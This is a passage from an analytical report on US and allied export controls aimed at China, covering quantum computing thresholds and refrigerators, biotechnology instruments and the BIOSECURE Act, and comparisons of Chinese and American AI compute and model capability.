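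Electronics at room temperature control the qubits through cables, and amplifiers inside the refrigerator strengthen the faint signals that come back. Every cable lets in some heat, so a machine with more qubits needs a more powerful refrigerator. One Chinese refrigerator for about 1,000 qubits has room for 3,600 lines and more than 100 amplifiers, according to 每经网's *国产稀释制冷机单核心制冷量达国际领先水平* (2026). Engineers would like to put the control chips inside the refrigerator to remove much of the cabling, but ordinary chips generally work only down to about −40°C.

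### Code-breaking and sensing

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly factor the big numbers on which much encryption depends. An intelligence agency can store encrypted messages today and read them once such a machine exists. When the Department of Commerce put Chinese quantum organisations on the Entity List in November 2021, it cited breaking encryption and developing unbreakable encryption, as well as "counter-stealth and counter-submarine applications". The submarine application would depend on quantum sensors, which measure magnetic fields or gravity very precisely.

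Code-breaking machines were still far off when the controls began. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would take just under a million qubits with an error rate of 0.1%. The largest general-purpose quantum computers then had little more than a thousand qubits. In *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export*, PC Gamer saw no logical reason to limit exports of such weak machines. The case for acting early is that the refrigerators and skills spread before the code-breaking machine exists, and a government cannot recall them afterwards. The drawback is that, for years, the controls mostly affect research physicists.

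### Trading qubits against errors

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) set the limits, which took effect on 6 September 2024. They depend on both the number of qubits and the average error of the controlled-NOT gate, an operation that flips one qubit depending on the state of another.

| Qubits | Needs a licence if the average error is at most |
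|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error |

Small errors matter because they accumulate. A calculation with 1,000 of these gates has a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake if each gate fails 0.1% of the time, but less than 2% if each fails 0.4% of the time. A larger machine can tolerate more errors because it can combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit, so the controls permit only lower-quality gates as the number of qubits rises.

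A qubit counts towards the total only if it works and the machine can fully control it and connect it to the others. The limits do not cover quantum annealers, which handle a narrower range of problems. D-Wave sells annealers with more than 4,000 qubits.

BIS chose the lowest limit, 34 qubits at that error rate, as a sign of "a high level of technological sophistication". The limit has little to do with what a machine can compute. One large ordinary server can simulate 34 qubits, because describing them takes about 17 billion numbers, or 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each.

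The components have separate limits:

| Component | Needs a licence if |
|---|---|
| Dilution refrigerators and similar systems | They provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours |
| Two-stage pulse tube coolers | They can stay below 4 kelvin and provide at least 1.5 watts of cooling at 4.2 kelvin or below |
| Control chips | They are designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below |
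| Signal amplifiers | They are designed to work below 1 kelvin at 2 to 15 gigahertz, with a noise figure under 0.015 decibels |
| Silicon and germanium | They contain more than a set share of isotopes without nuclear spin |

Nuclear spin makes an atom act like a tiny magnet, which disturbs qubits built in silicon or germanium. The rule also covers certain machines that test qubit chips at low temperatures before installation, because the machines shorten a slow part of development.

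### One machine and its refrigerator

Zuchongzhi 3.0, a superconducting processor from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), has 105 qubits. Its makers reported in *Physical Review Letters* in March 2025 that its two-qubit gates had an average error of 0.38%. An American company could export the same machine without a licence under this rule, which covers computers with 100 to 199 qubits only if their error is 0.1% or lower. Google's Willow, which also has 105 qubits and a similar error rate, would not be covered either. The company would need a licence if it cut the error to about a quarter of its present level, or if it built a machine with 500 qubits and the same error.

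The company could also export the qubit chip and specially designed control equipment, because the rule covers these parts only if they are for a computer above the limits. The refrigerator, however, has its own limit. The ez-Q F1500, the Chinese model with 3,600 lines, provides 1,700 microwatts of cooling power at 0.1 kelvin, almost three times that limit. An American refrigerator that powerful would need a licence even if the computer inside it did not.

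Refrigerators were therefore a more immediate obstacle for Chinese laboratories than the limits on complete computers. Anhuinews' *China's First Single‑Core High‑Cooling‑Power Dilution Refrigerator Unveiled* (2026) reports that most mainstream models with one cooling unit provide 400 to 800 microwatts, so the 600-microwatt limit is in the middle of that range. BIS reasoned that basic research tends to use weaker systems and the development of larger computers tends to use stronger ones, but acknowledged that the distinction was "not clear-cut". A Chinese university outside the Entity List could still buy a 500-microwatt model. Buyers of weak AI chips can connect them with cables, but the university could not easily combine two refrigerators into one large one.

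### Chinese institutes on the Entity List

The Entity List had already closed this route to the most important Chinese buyers. In 2021 the Commerce Department announced that it had added eight Chinese technology organisations to the list as part of its quantum effort. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) gave a reason related to quantum technology for only three of them: a national physics laboratory in Hefei, the company QuantumCTek and its Shanghai affiliate. It listed the other five, mostly chip companies, for supporting military modernisation.

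A much larger group followed in May 2024, when BIS added 22 organisations over quantum technology, according to IoT World Today's *Chinese Companies Banned from Importing US Quantum Tech* (2024). They included USTC and four branches of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The same rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) listed the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences and a specialist in cooling equipment, the 16th Research Institute of the state electronics group CETC. Selling these organisations even a weak American refrigerator now required a licence, which officials would probably refuse.

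The controls generally exempt fundamental research, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), so joint research could continue under the rules. But the Defense Department may reject grant proposals from American scientists with ties to a listed institute.

### Matching rules among allies

American controls alone would have left Chinese buyers with good alternatives, because Bluefors in Finland and Oxford Instruments in Britain are two of the leading makers of dilution refrigerators. Governments usually agree on such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, but it decides by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block agreement. Several governments therefore adopted the same limits separately. PC Gamer cites a *New Scientist* investigation that found matching limits in several countries and reported that the British government was unwilling to explain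 the reasoning behind its own.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built its rule around these agreements. Exporters need a licence to send the items anywhere in the world, unless the destination has adopted equivalent controls on the same item. When a licence is required, BIS by default approves exports to close partners and refuses exports to China. It decides other cases individually.

Exporters have to check the exemption item by item. The first table, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), exempted refrigerators exported to Germany, Italy and Britain. Australia and France qualified for cold control chips but not for amplifiers. Finland's own list, translated in Aalto University's *National Control List* (2024), took effect on 15 September. Two days later BIS added Finland, Denmark and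 Japan to the table for some items, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Eligiblity Table for New Advanced Tech License Exception* (2024). In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers, cryogenic coolers and related parts to the EU's common control list, which made the rules more uniform across member states.

### Researchers from China in American laboratories

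Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Applied strictly, this "deemed export" rule would have required American quantum laboratories to get a licence for each new Chinese colleague who worked with the controlled technology.

BIS instead issued a general licence that lets employers share quantum technology with them. Employers must report each year who has received it and tell BIS within 30 days if one of these people leaves. BIS can also require an individual licence for someone if it has concerns about their access. People already employed on 6 September 2024 were exempt from the licence requirement.

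BIS explained that more than half of quantum-related degrees in the United States go to temporary residents, and that a strict rule would be "devastating" to progress. The decision protected American research but left a gap. A Chinese physicist can learn to design a controlled amplifier in an American laboratory and take that knowledge home, even though the laboratory would need a licence to send the amplifier to China. BIS left open a stricter approach by asking for comments on ending the general licence.

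### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025 the Treasury Department has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers or produce critical parts for them. In March 2025 BIS cited quantum technology among its reasons for adding about 80 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List.

The technical limits have not changed. Base's *ECCN 4A906*, a copy of the control list from October 2026, has the same combinations of qubit counts and error rates as the 2024 rule. The remote access rule of November 2026 concerns AI chips, so under BIS's older view that selling computing time is not an export, American companies still seem able to rent quantum computers to many Chinese users.

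### Chinese refrigerators

QuantumCTek completed its first ez-Q F1500 dilution refrigerator in June 2026, after almost five years on the Entity List. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had finished a prototype in 2025. *国产单核心大冷量稀释制冷机成功下线* (何, 2026) reports that development took two years and that the pulse tube cooler, temperature controller and thermometers are all Chinese-made. Deliveries were due to begin in the second half of 2026. The performance figures come from the developers, and one completed unit does not show that QuantumCTek can make many reliable ones.

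A team at the Baimahu Laboratory in Hangzhou has since described in more detail how hard such equipment is to make. The team began work on a pulse tube cooler in 2024, and by July 2026 the cooler provided 1.8 to 2 watts of cooling at 4.2 kelvin, above the American limit of 1.5 watts. *45分钟内降至约-269℃* (周, 谢 and 王, 2026) reports that early production sometimes yielded one good unit in five. Each cooler uses thousands of thin metal mesh discs, and in one afternoon the team sorted more than 5,000 by hand to find about 2,000 it could use. Stamping left rough edges on the discs, so the team later cut them by another method.

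The cooler has passed production checks, but Gan Zhihua, a specialist at Zhejiang University, said that teams in Nanjing, Hefei and Guangzhou were still some way from mass production. QuantumCTek is based in Hefei, so the Chinese-made coolers in its refrigerators may still be available only in small numbers.

The Hangzhou team kept the shape and connections of foreign coolers so that customers could switch without redesigning anything. This substitutes a Chinese supplier for a foreign one without changing the technology. A laboratory could therefore switch back just as easily if the controls ended, though few would want to depend on foreign suppliers again.

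### Processors, funding and the question of delay

Chinese processors follow the same technical route as Google's. In December 2024 Google published evidence that its logical qubits became more reliable as it used more physical qubits for each one, an essential step towards a large machine. USTC published a similar result a year later with its 107-qubit processor, Zuchongzhi 3.2. Google's error rate roughly halved with each increase in the size of the logical qubit, while USTC's fell by about 30%.

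USTC was therefore behind, but the gap does not seem to have grown since the first listings. Google announced its 53-qubit Sycamore processor in October 2019, and USTC followed with a 66-qubit one about 20 months later. These comparisons are a weak test of the 2024 rule, because laboratories can keep using refrigerators bought before it. A refrigerator shortage would matter more for machines with a thousand qubits, which need more cooling than most imported models provide.

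China has also built larger processors with Chinese electronics. In April 2024, five months before the rule, the Chinese Academy of Sciences delivered a 504-qubit chip to QuantumCTek, mainly to test control equipment the company had developed. The chip later went into a computer called Tianyan-504. Whether an equivalent American machine would need a licence also depends on its error rate, for which the American limit at that size is 0.4%.

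Much of this work would have happened without the controls. China made quantum communication and computing a major national science project in 2016, five years before the first listings. By mid-2021 the Institute of Physics in Beijing had a dilution refrigerator running below 11 millikelvin. The state has continued to fund the field. State-owned China Telecom agreed in 2024 to take control of QuantumCTek for about 1.9 billion yuan ($265 million), and a state-backed venture fund announced in March 2025 is meant to raise about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) for quantum technology, AI and other fields. China publishes no full account of its quantum spending, and the commonly quoted estimate of $15 billion rests largely on announced plans.

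The controls probably had more influence on refrigerators. 汪 (2026), in *国内首台单核心大冷量稀释制冷机问世*, blames a foreign monopoly and an equipment embargo for holding China back. That account benefits QuantumCTek by making each new product look like a national achievement, but the timing is consistent with it. Both the large refrigerator and the Hangzhou cooler came from work that began around 2024, when BIS listed the main Chinese institutes and European suppliers came under matching rules. The controls may have deprived Chinese laboratories of the most powerful refrigerators for a year or two, and they gave Chinese manufacturers customers who could no longer rely on imports.

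## Controls on biotechnology equipment

Biotechnology came first on the list of emerging technologies that BIS published in 2018, but it is harder to control than chips. No biotechnology company has a position like ASML's in chipmaking, so a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy a DNA sequencer from one American company can try another, or a British or Chinese one. Hospitals also use many of the instruments that would interest a military researcher, for example to diagnose leukaemia. Much of the value lies in information, which is easy to send abroad. The genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 has about 30,000 letters and fits into 7.5 kilobytes, so anyone can email it. Chinese biologists who train in the United States can also take their skills home, as quantum physicists can.

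### Pathogens and synthesis machines

The oldest controls aim to stop states and terrorists from acquiring biological weapons. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of about forty governments and the European Union, began coordinating export controls on chemicals in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. It later extended the controls to biology. Its members, which do not include China, agree on common lists, and each writes them into its own law.

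The lists cover dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, along with equipment such as fermenters, freeze-dryers and chambers for testing aerosols. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada, members should refuse a licence if they are concerned that an item might go into a weapons programme. A Chinese vaccine factory may therefore get a fermenter that a suspected weapons laboratory would be refused. The Group revises its lists as risks change, and has added four marine toxins and dropped cholera toxin (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

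Controls on samples of a virus matter less if a laboratory can build the virus's DNA from a computer file. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added DNA synthesizers to the US control list after the Australia Group's February 2017 meeting. The Group has defined the controlled machines as those that are at least partly automated and can make continuous strands longer than 1,500 letters, with an error rate below 5%, in a single run. The poliovirus genome has about 7,500 letters, so someone working with 1,500-letter strands would have to make five and join them. The Bureau's *Commerce Control List* (2021) extended the controls to software for these machines.

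In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) added export controls on automated machines that make peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Some toxins are peptides, as are many medicines, including the obesity drug tirzepatide. The control came too late to keep the technology out of China. WuXi AppTec, a Shanghai company that develops and makes drugs for others, had peptide reactors with a combined volume of about 41,000 litres at the end of 2024, and Western drug companies were among its main customers. The control may still help stop a small weapons programme in a country without such an industry.

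### The laboratory instruments rule of January 2025

On 16 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls beyond equipment for making biological material to two kinds of measuring instrument. Its *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) covers high-parameter flow cytometers and some mass spectrometers.

A flow cytometer sends cells past a laser one at a time. Researchers first attach fluorescent dyes to the proteins they want to study, and detectors measure the light that each cell gives off. In a conventional instrument, each dye has its own detector. A spectral instrument measures every dye across many detectors and then works out how much of each is present by solving:

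y = M × a

Here y is the list of detector readings for one cell, M holds the known spectrum of each dye, and a is the unknown amount of each dye. Solving for a lets researchers combine dyes whose colours overlap. An instrument that takes 30 measurements from each of 10,000 cells a second produces more than a billion measurements an hour. A cell sorter takes the same measurements and also separates the cells into groups.

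The rule covers cytometers and sorters that are specially designed for spectral analysis or have at least 26 detectors or channels.

A mass spectrometer identifies molecules by their mass. In the instruments that BIS controls, a liquid column first separates a mixture of proteins. Most laboratories use bottom-up analysis, which cuts proteins into fragments before weighing them. Top-down analysis weighs them whole, which preserves information about the chemical changes that cells make to proteins. A protein with ten places where such a change can occur can exist in 1,024 forms. Fragments can show that half the copies have a change at one place and half have a change at another, but often not whether these are the same copies.

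Among mass spectrometers, the rule covers only those "specially designed" for top-down analysis. Whether an instrument meets that test can be disputed, because some high-resolution models can do both top-down and other kinds of analysis. BIS also excluded flow cytometers and mass spectrometers that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised as medical devices, so hospitals in China can still buy those models.

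BIS reviews licence applications for China and Macau under a presumption of denial. Exports to close partners need no licence, and exports to many other countries can qualify for an exception. The rule also covers the technology for developing or producing the instruments, but not the skill of using them. A Chinese researcher in Boston can run a controlled cytometer and publish the results. A Chinese company could also send mouse cells to a laboratory in Singapore and get the data back, much as an AI developer rents chips abroad.

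The rule did not add its own foreign direct product rule, so it covers an instrument from Sony in Japan only if the instrument meets an older, more general test, such as the one for 25% American content. Cytek, the Californian company that did most to popularise spectral cytometers, already had a factory in Wuxi. Chinese companies such as Mindray make simpler cytometers for hospitals. High-resolution mass spectrometers are probably harder for China to replace, because a few companies such as Thermo Fisher and Bruker dominate that market.

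BIS expected to handle about 1,170 extra licences a year under the rule, compared with the 1,600 applications it had expected for AI chips in 2022. It did not estimate how much the rule would slow Chinese research. Outsiders cannot easily measure this, because ordinary trade statistics do not separate a 26-detector cytometer from a 25-detector one. The government can count shipments more easily, since exporters must file an electronic record for each controlled instrument they send to China.

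### Why BIS worried about training data

BIS restricted the instruments largely because of the data they produce. It said that high-parameter cytometers let scientists quickly produce "large, high-information biological datasets", and warned that other countries could use such data to train AI for military purposes, including human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new synthetic materials and "possibly biological weapons" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

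A biological design model needs many measured examples to learn how a molecule's sequence affects what it does. A laboratory might make 100,000 versions of a protein, put each into a different cell, and add a dye that lights up the cells whose version binds to a chosen target. A sorter separates bright cells from dim ones, and a sequencer identifies the versions in each group. The resulting table of sequences and measured effects could be used to train a model that helps design better medicines or more harmful toxins.

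However, this experiment usually needs only one or two dyes, so an uncontrolled sorter could do it. Instruments above the limit are more useful for describing many types of cell in detail, as in research on the immune system. The rule also leaves out sequencers, which supply half the data in this example. Public collections such as the Protein Data Bank already hold much of the data that developers use to train protein models. BIS had a reasonable concern about biological data, but the rule restricts only a small part of the equipment that can produce it.

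### Limits on genetic data

The United States restricts some of the data directly. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred Americans from most commercial transactions that would give China, or companies under Chinese control, access to the genomes of more than 100 Americans. The threshold is 1,000 people for some other data, such as large-scale measurements of human proteins. The ban applies even if names are removed, because a genome can identify its owner. The rule exempts data that companies need for FDA-regulated clinical trials and for drug approvals.

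The National Institutes of Health stopped Chinese institutions from using its controlled-access databases in April 2025. Researchers there can still download non-human sequences from its public database, GenBank.

China restricted such transfers earlier. Under a regulation that took effect in July 2019, foreign organisations may not collect or store human genetic material in China themselves. They need a Chinese partner, and officials must review many joint projects and transfers abroad. As a result, the law now separates the two countries more clearly in human genetic data than in any other part of biotechnology. Both governments want to keep their citizens' genomes from other countries, so this separation would probably continue even if the United States lifted its equipment controls.

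### The BIOSECURE Act

Unlike export controls, which restrict what Chinese biotechnology companies can buy from the United States, the BIOSECURE Act restricts what the US government buys from them. President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025 as section 851 of the annual defence act. According to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2026), a federal agency may not make, extend or renew a contract with a company that uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to carry out that contract. The law also restricts grants.

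Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes a broad definition of equipment and services that includes laboratory instruments and their software, research services, data storage, disease detection and genealogy. A company selling a vaccine to the government could not use a listed Chinese laboratory for that vaccine, but could still use the laboratory for a drug sold only to private customers.

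Earlier versions of the bill named five companies (BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics, WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics), but the final law names none. Instead, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must publish a list, drawing on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies and on its own review with other agencies. Sidley says companies on the Defense Department's list are designated automatically, while Hogan Lovells' *US House passes FY 2026 NDAA that includes BIOSECURE* notes that the final text narrowed the automatic provision in the Senate's version.

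The restrictions will take time to start. The table uses the deadlines in Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2025), on the assumption that officials use all the time the law allows.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| OMB publishes its first list | 18 December 2026 |
| OMB issues guidance | 16 June 2027 |
| Officials revise the federal purchasing rules | 16 June 2028 |
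| The ban begins for companies on the Defense Department's list | 15 August 2028 |
| The ban begins for other listed companies | 14 September 2028 |

In early December 2026, the law was therefore in force but did not yet stop anyone from using a Chinese supplier. It also contains exemptions and transition periods for some existing business.

### WuXi AppTec in court

Being on the Defense Department's list can hurt a company long before the BIOSECURE restrictions begin. The department listed WuXi AppTec on 8 June 2026, and the company sued three days later. On 7 August Judge James Boasberg ordered the department not to give the listing any effect during the case. By then, customers and suppliers had ended contracts or moved business to competitors, as 陈 (2026) reports in *药明康德挑战1260H认定获得“阶段性胜利”，美国当地法院批准初步禁令申请*.

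The court found serious problems with all three of the department's reasons. The department claimed that a fund linked to the state aircraft maker AVIC held 5.32% of WuXi AppTec, but that figure was the share of the fund's assets invested in the company's stock. WuXi AppTec put the fund's stake at about 0.001%.

The other two reasons rested on Chinese government records of approvals for research with human genetic material. The department said that a WuXi AppTec subsidiary had won approval to study a drug with a military hospital. But the records listed the Danish company Novo Nordisk as the applicant, the hospital as the place of research, and the subsidiary as one of three outside laboratories. The department made a similar mistake about the company's work on studies involving universities with defence links.

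The Defense Department removed WuXi AppTec from its military company list in November, though "without prejudice" to listing it again, according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026). The case shows how hard it is to establish military ties in an industry where one laboratory may test samples for hundreds of clients, but it does not prove that the company has none.

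### Illumina and MGI

DNA sequencing is the area of biotechnology equipment where Chinese and American technology have come closest to separating. In 2010 the Chinese genomics company BGI bought 128 sequencers from Illumina, the San Diego company that led the world market. In 2013 it bought Complete Genomics, a struggling Californian competitor, for about $118 million. BGI used its technology to launch its own sequencer in 2015, and BGI's affiliate MGI now makes them. China had an alternative to Illumina ten years before the 2025 instruments rule.

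Trade measures have since pushed the two markets further apart. In February 2025 China put Illumina on its "unreliable entity" list, accusing it of discriminating against Chinese companies. In March it banned Illumina from exporting sequencers to China, which had provided about 7% of the company's sales in 2024. China lifted the ban in November 2025 as part of the trade truce but left Illumina on the list. A Chinese hospital that fears politics could interrupt its supplies again still has good reason to choose MGI.

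The United States has also acted against BGI and MGI. BIS put several BGI units on the Entity List in 2020 and 2023, partly over the surveillance of minorities. The Defense Department added BGI to its own list in June 2026, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026). Since 29 October 2026, US customs officers have had to presume that goods from BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI involve forced labour, and stop them unless the importer proves otherwise. The government's main finding was that the companies use genetic data to help run mass surveillance in Xinjiang, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). The companies deny the allegations. MGI told the state-run Global Times that it would contest the listing and that the United States was a limited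 part of its business, as Ma (2026) reports in *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting; ‘forced labor’ allegations absurd*.

Illumina's and MGI's machines use different chemistry and supplies, so a laboratory that switches has some reason to stay with its new supplier. But both can produce the same standard type of file, which the same software can analyse, so changing sequencers is much easier than moving an AI model from CUDA to CANN. The American and Chinese markets are closing to each other's sequencing suppliers, but scientists in both countries still use largely the same methods.

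China's commerce ministry is adding 40 products, some of them in biotechnology, to a list of products that require registration before export, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

### Drug development

Drug companies in the two countries have become more dependent on each other. WuXi AppTec's revenue from American clients rose 34% in 2025 to 31.3 billion yuan ($4.6 billion), or 72% of its total, according to Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List* (2026). Congress had been debating the BIOSECURE bill for most of the two years before. Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese pharmaceutical firms’ cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist* that when the Defense Department listed the company as a Chinese military company in June 2026, analysts still did not expect cooperation between multinational and Chinese drug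 companies to slow.

Western companies also buy the rights to drugs that Chinese companies discover. In May 2025 Pfizer agreed to pay the Chinese company 3SBio $1.25 billion upfront, and up to $4.8 billion later, for the rights to a cancer drug outside mainland China. China's drug regulator counted more than 150 such licensing deals in 2025, worth over $130 billion. Chinese companies will receive less than that, because most of the money depends on whether the drugs succeed. Western companies would not sign such deals if Chinese research had become incompatible with theirs. The two sides test drugs in similar ways and submit the results to the same regulators.

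On 22 October 2026, the US Treasury proposed a rule that would require Americans to report certain investments in Chinese biotechnology and would ban others. The rule would cover share purchases, some loans and joint ventures. Owens and Bettelheim (2026), in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*, note that the proposal does not list licensing deals among the transactions it covers. The rule would affect the "NewCo" model, according to Barrie (2026), in *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt*. In a typical NewCo deal, investors set up a new company outside China to develop a Chinese drug, and the Chinese company takes a stake in it.

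The Biotech Investment National Security Act, a bill in Congress, would also let the Treasury review licensing deals, according to Stacker's *If Congress starts reviewing licensing deals, diligence gets a documentation problem* (2026). Such reviews could separate the two countries' drug industries more than the controls on cytometers do, because many Chinese discoveries reach American patients through licensing.

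## How much the controls slowed Chinese AI

Researchers can measure the effect of export controls more easily in AI than in quantum computing or biotechnology, because chipmakers publish specifications and anyone can test a new model soon after its release. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei was on course to make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Yet the best Chinese models were about two to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test.

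People who look at different gaps reach opposite conclusions. McGuire focuses on chips and compute and concludes that the controls are working. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was a reaction to a single Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### The gap between single chips

McGuire compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. He estimated that the best American chip had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best, and he expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. McGuire supports the controls and made this forecast to argue against selling the H200 to China.

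The fivefold figure depends on 4-bit arithmetic. The B300's TPP is 56,000, which is 4.7 times the Ascend 910C's TPP of about 12,000. If both chips work with 8-bit numbers, the ratio is only about three. But Huawei's chips fall further short of their peak speeds than Nvidia's do. The 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's TPP, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed only 60% as well.

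His figure for 2027 may be too high. He expected Huawei to have nothing as good as an H200 until it released the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of that year, but Huawei now plans to release one version of the chip in early 2027. If that version only matched the H200, his ratio would fall from seventeen to about thirteen.

The gap is much smaller per dollar. IFP calculated that the H200 offers only about 16% more processing power per dollar than the 910C, and 32% more memory bandwidth. The number of chips Huawei can make therefore matters more than the speed of each one.

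### The gap in yearly production

To compare production, McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company would make by the performance of each chip. He used two sets of assumptions for Huawei, one matching the highest public estimates of its 2025 output and the other doubling them.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, lower assumption | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
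| Huawei chips, higher assumption | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, higher assumption | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The 2025 share can be checked from the number of chips and their total processing performance (TPP). On the higher assumption, Huawei's 800,000 Ascend 910Cs would have a combined TPP of 9.6 billion. About four-fifths of Nvidia's 4.5 million chips were Blackwells and the rest were Hoppers. If every Blackwell had the B300's TPP, Nvidia's total would be about 216 billion, and Huawei's would be 4.4% of that.

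In the forecast, Huawei's share falls even though its output grows fivefold, because Nvidia's chips improve quickly while the Ascend 950 has a lower total processing performance than the 910C. On the lower assumption, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

Evidence from 2026 fits the forecast fairly well. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year, even after adding stockpiled and smuggled memory to the Chinese supply. Bresnick gives a lower figure, less than 1% of what Huawei's American competitors produce, based on a reported 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips. Some of the difference arises because Nvidia is only one of those competitors. McGuire noted that Google's AI chips alone might have added about a third to Nvidia's total in 2025.

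Huawei's expected revenue also suggests that its output is below McGuire's higher assumption. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). McGuire assumed that the number of chips would rise two and a half times. Because Huawei also raised its prices that year, a 60% rise in revenue suggests that the number of chips would grow more slowly than he assumed, unless the new models are much cheaper.

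IFP used a different method and reached a similar result, estimating that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026 if there were no exports to China and no smuggling. The range depends on whether American developers use 4-bit arithmetic. But Nvidia did export to China, with $2.4 billion of Hopper sales there in a single quarter. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, with as much processing power as more than 100,000 Ascend 910Cs.

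### All the chips that China can use

Production figures leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies already own or rent. To add up different kinds of chips, researchers count in "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that researchers divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, so a chip with half the speed counts as 0.5.

One ChinaTalk writer estimated the AI compute available to China at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up chip shipments, Chinese production, reported smuggling and estimated use of Western cloud services. A colleague instead estimated how much compute Chinese AI services would need and got 2.8 million. The two did not share their numbers until both had finished, but their agreement is only limited support for the estimate because the second writer acknowledged that his method involved much more guessing.

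Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* implies a slightly lower total for Chinese compute, around 2 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of the total. Trade records give some support to a large figure for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

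The world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China's share was therefore about 12% to 16%, although these counts differ in date and method. Google had about 5 million, roughly twice China's total, and five American companies owned over 70% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

By these estimates, the five American companies have about four to six times as much compute as all of China. This gap is much smaller than the gap in chip production because China still relies heavily on chips designed in the United States. If imports, smuggling and foreign rental all stopped, the gap in compute would widen each year towards the gap in production.

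### How far behind the models are

Researchers usually measure a model's lag by finding the first American model that reached the same score and counting the days since its release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) did this with a common index of test results. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi.

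Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This mostly compares China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a much longer lag for another Chinese model. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated each model's ability with a formula from exam research:

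P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

P is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated both θ and δ by fitting the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

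DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of this difference. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a public mathematics competition, but they scored 44% and 78% on a programming test that CAISI had never published. Developers can train on a test's questions, deliberately or by accident, only if the questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 sets of tests, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

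The table also includes an average by Epoch AI, Barry's estimate of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and a personal judgement by the blogger thezvi in *On Kimi K3*.

| Source | Model or models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
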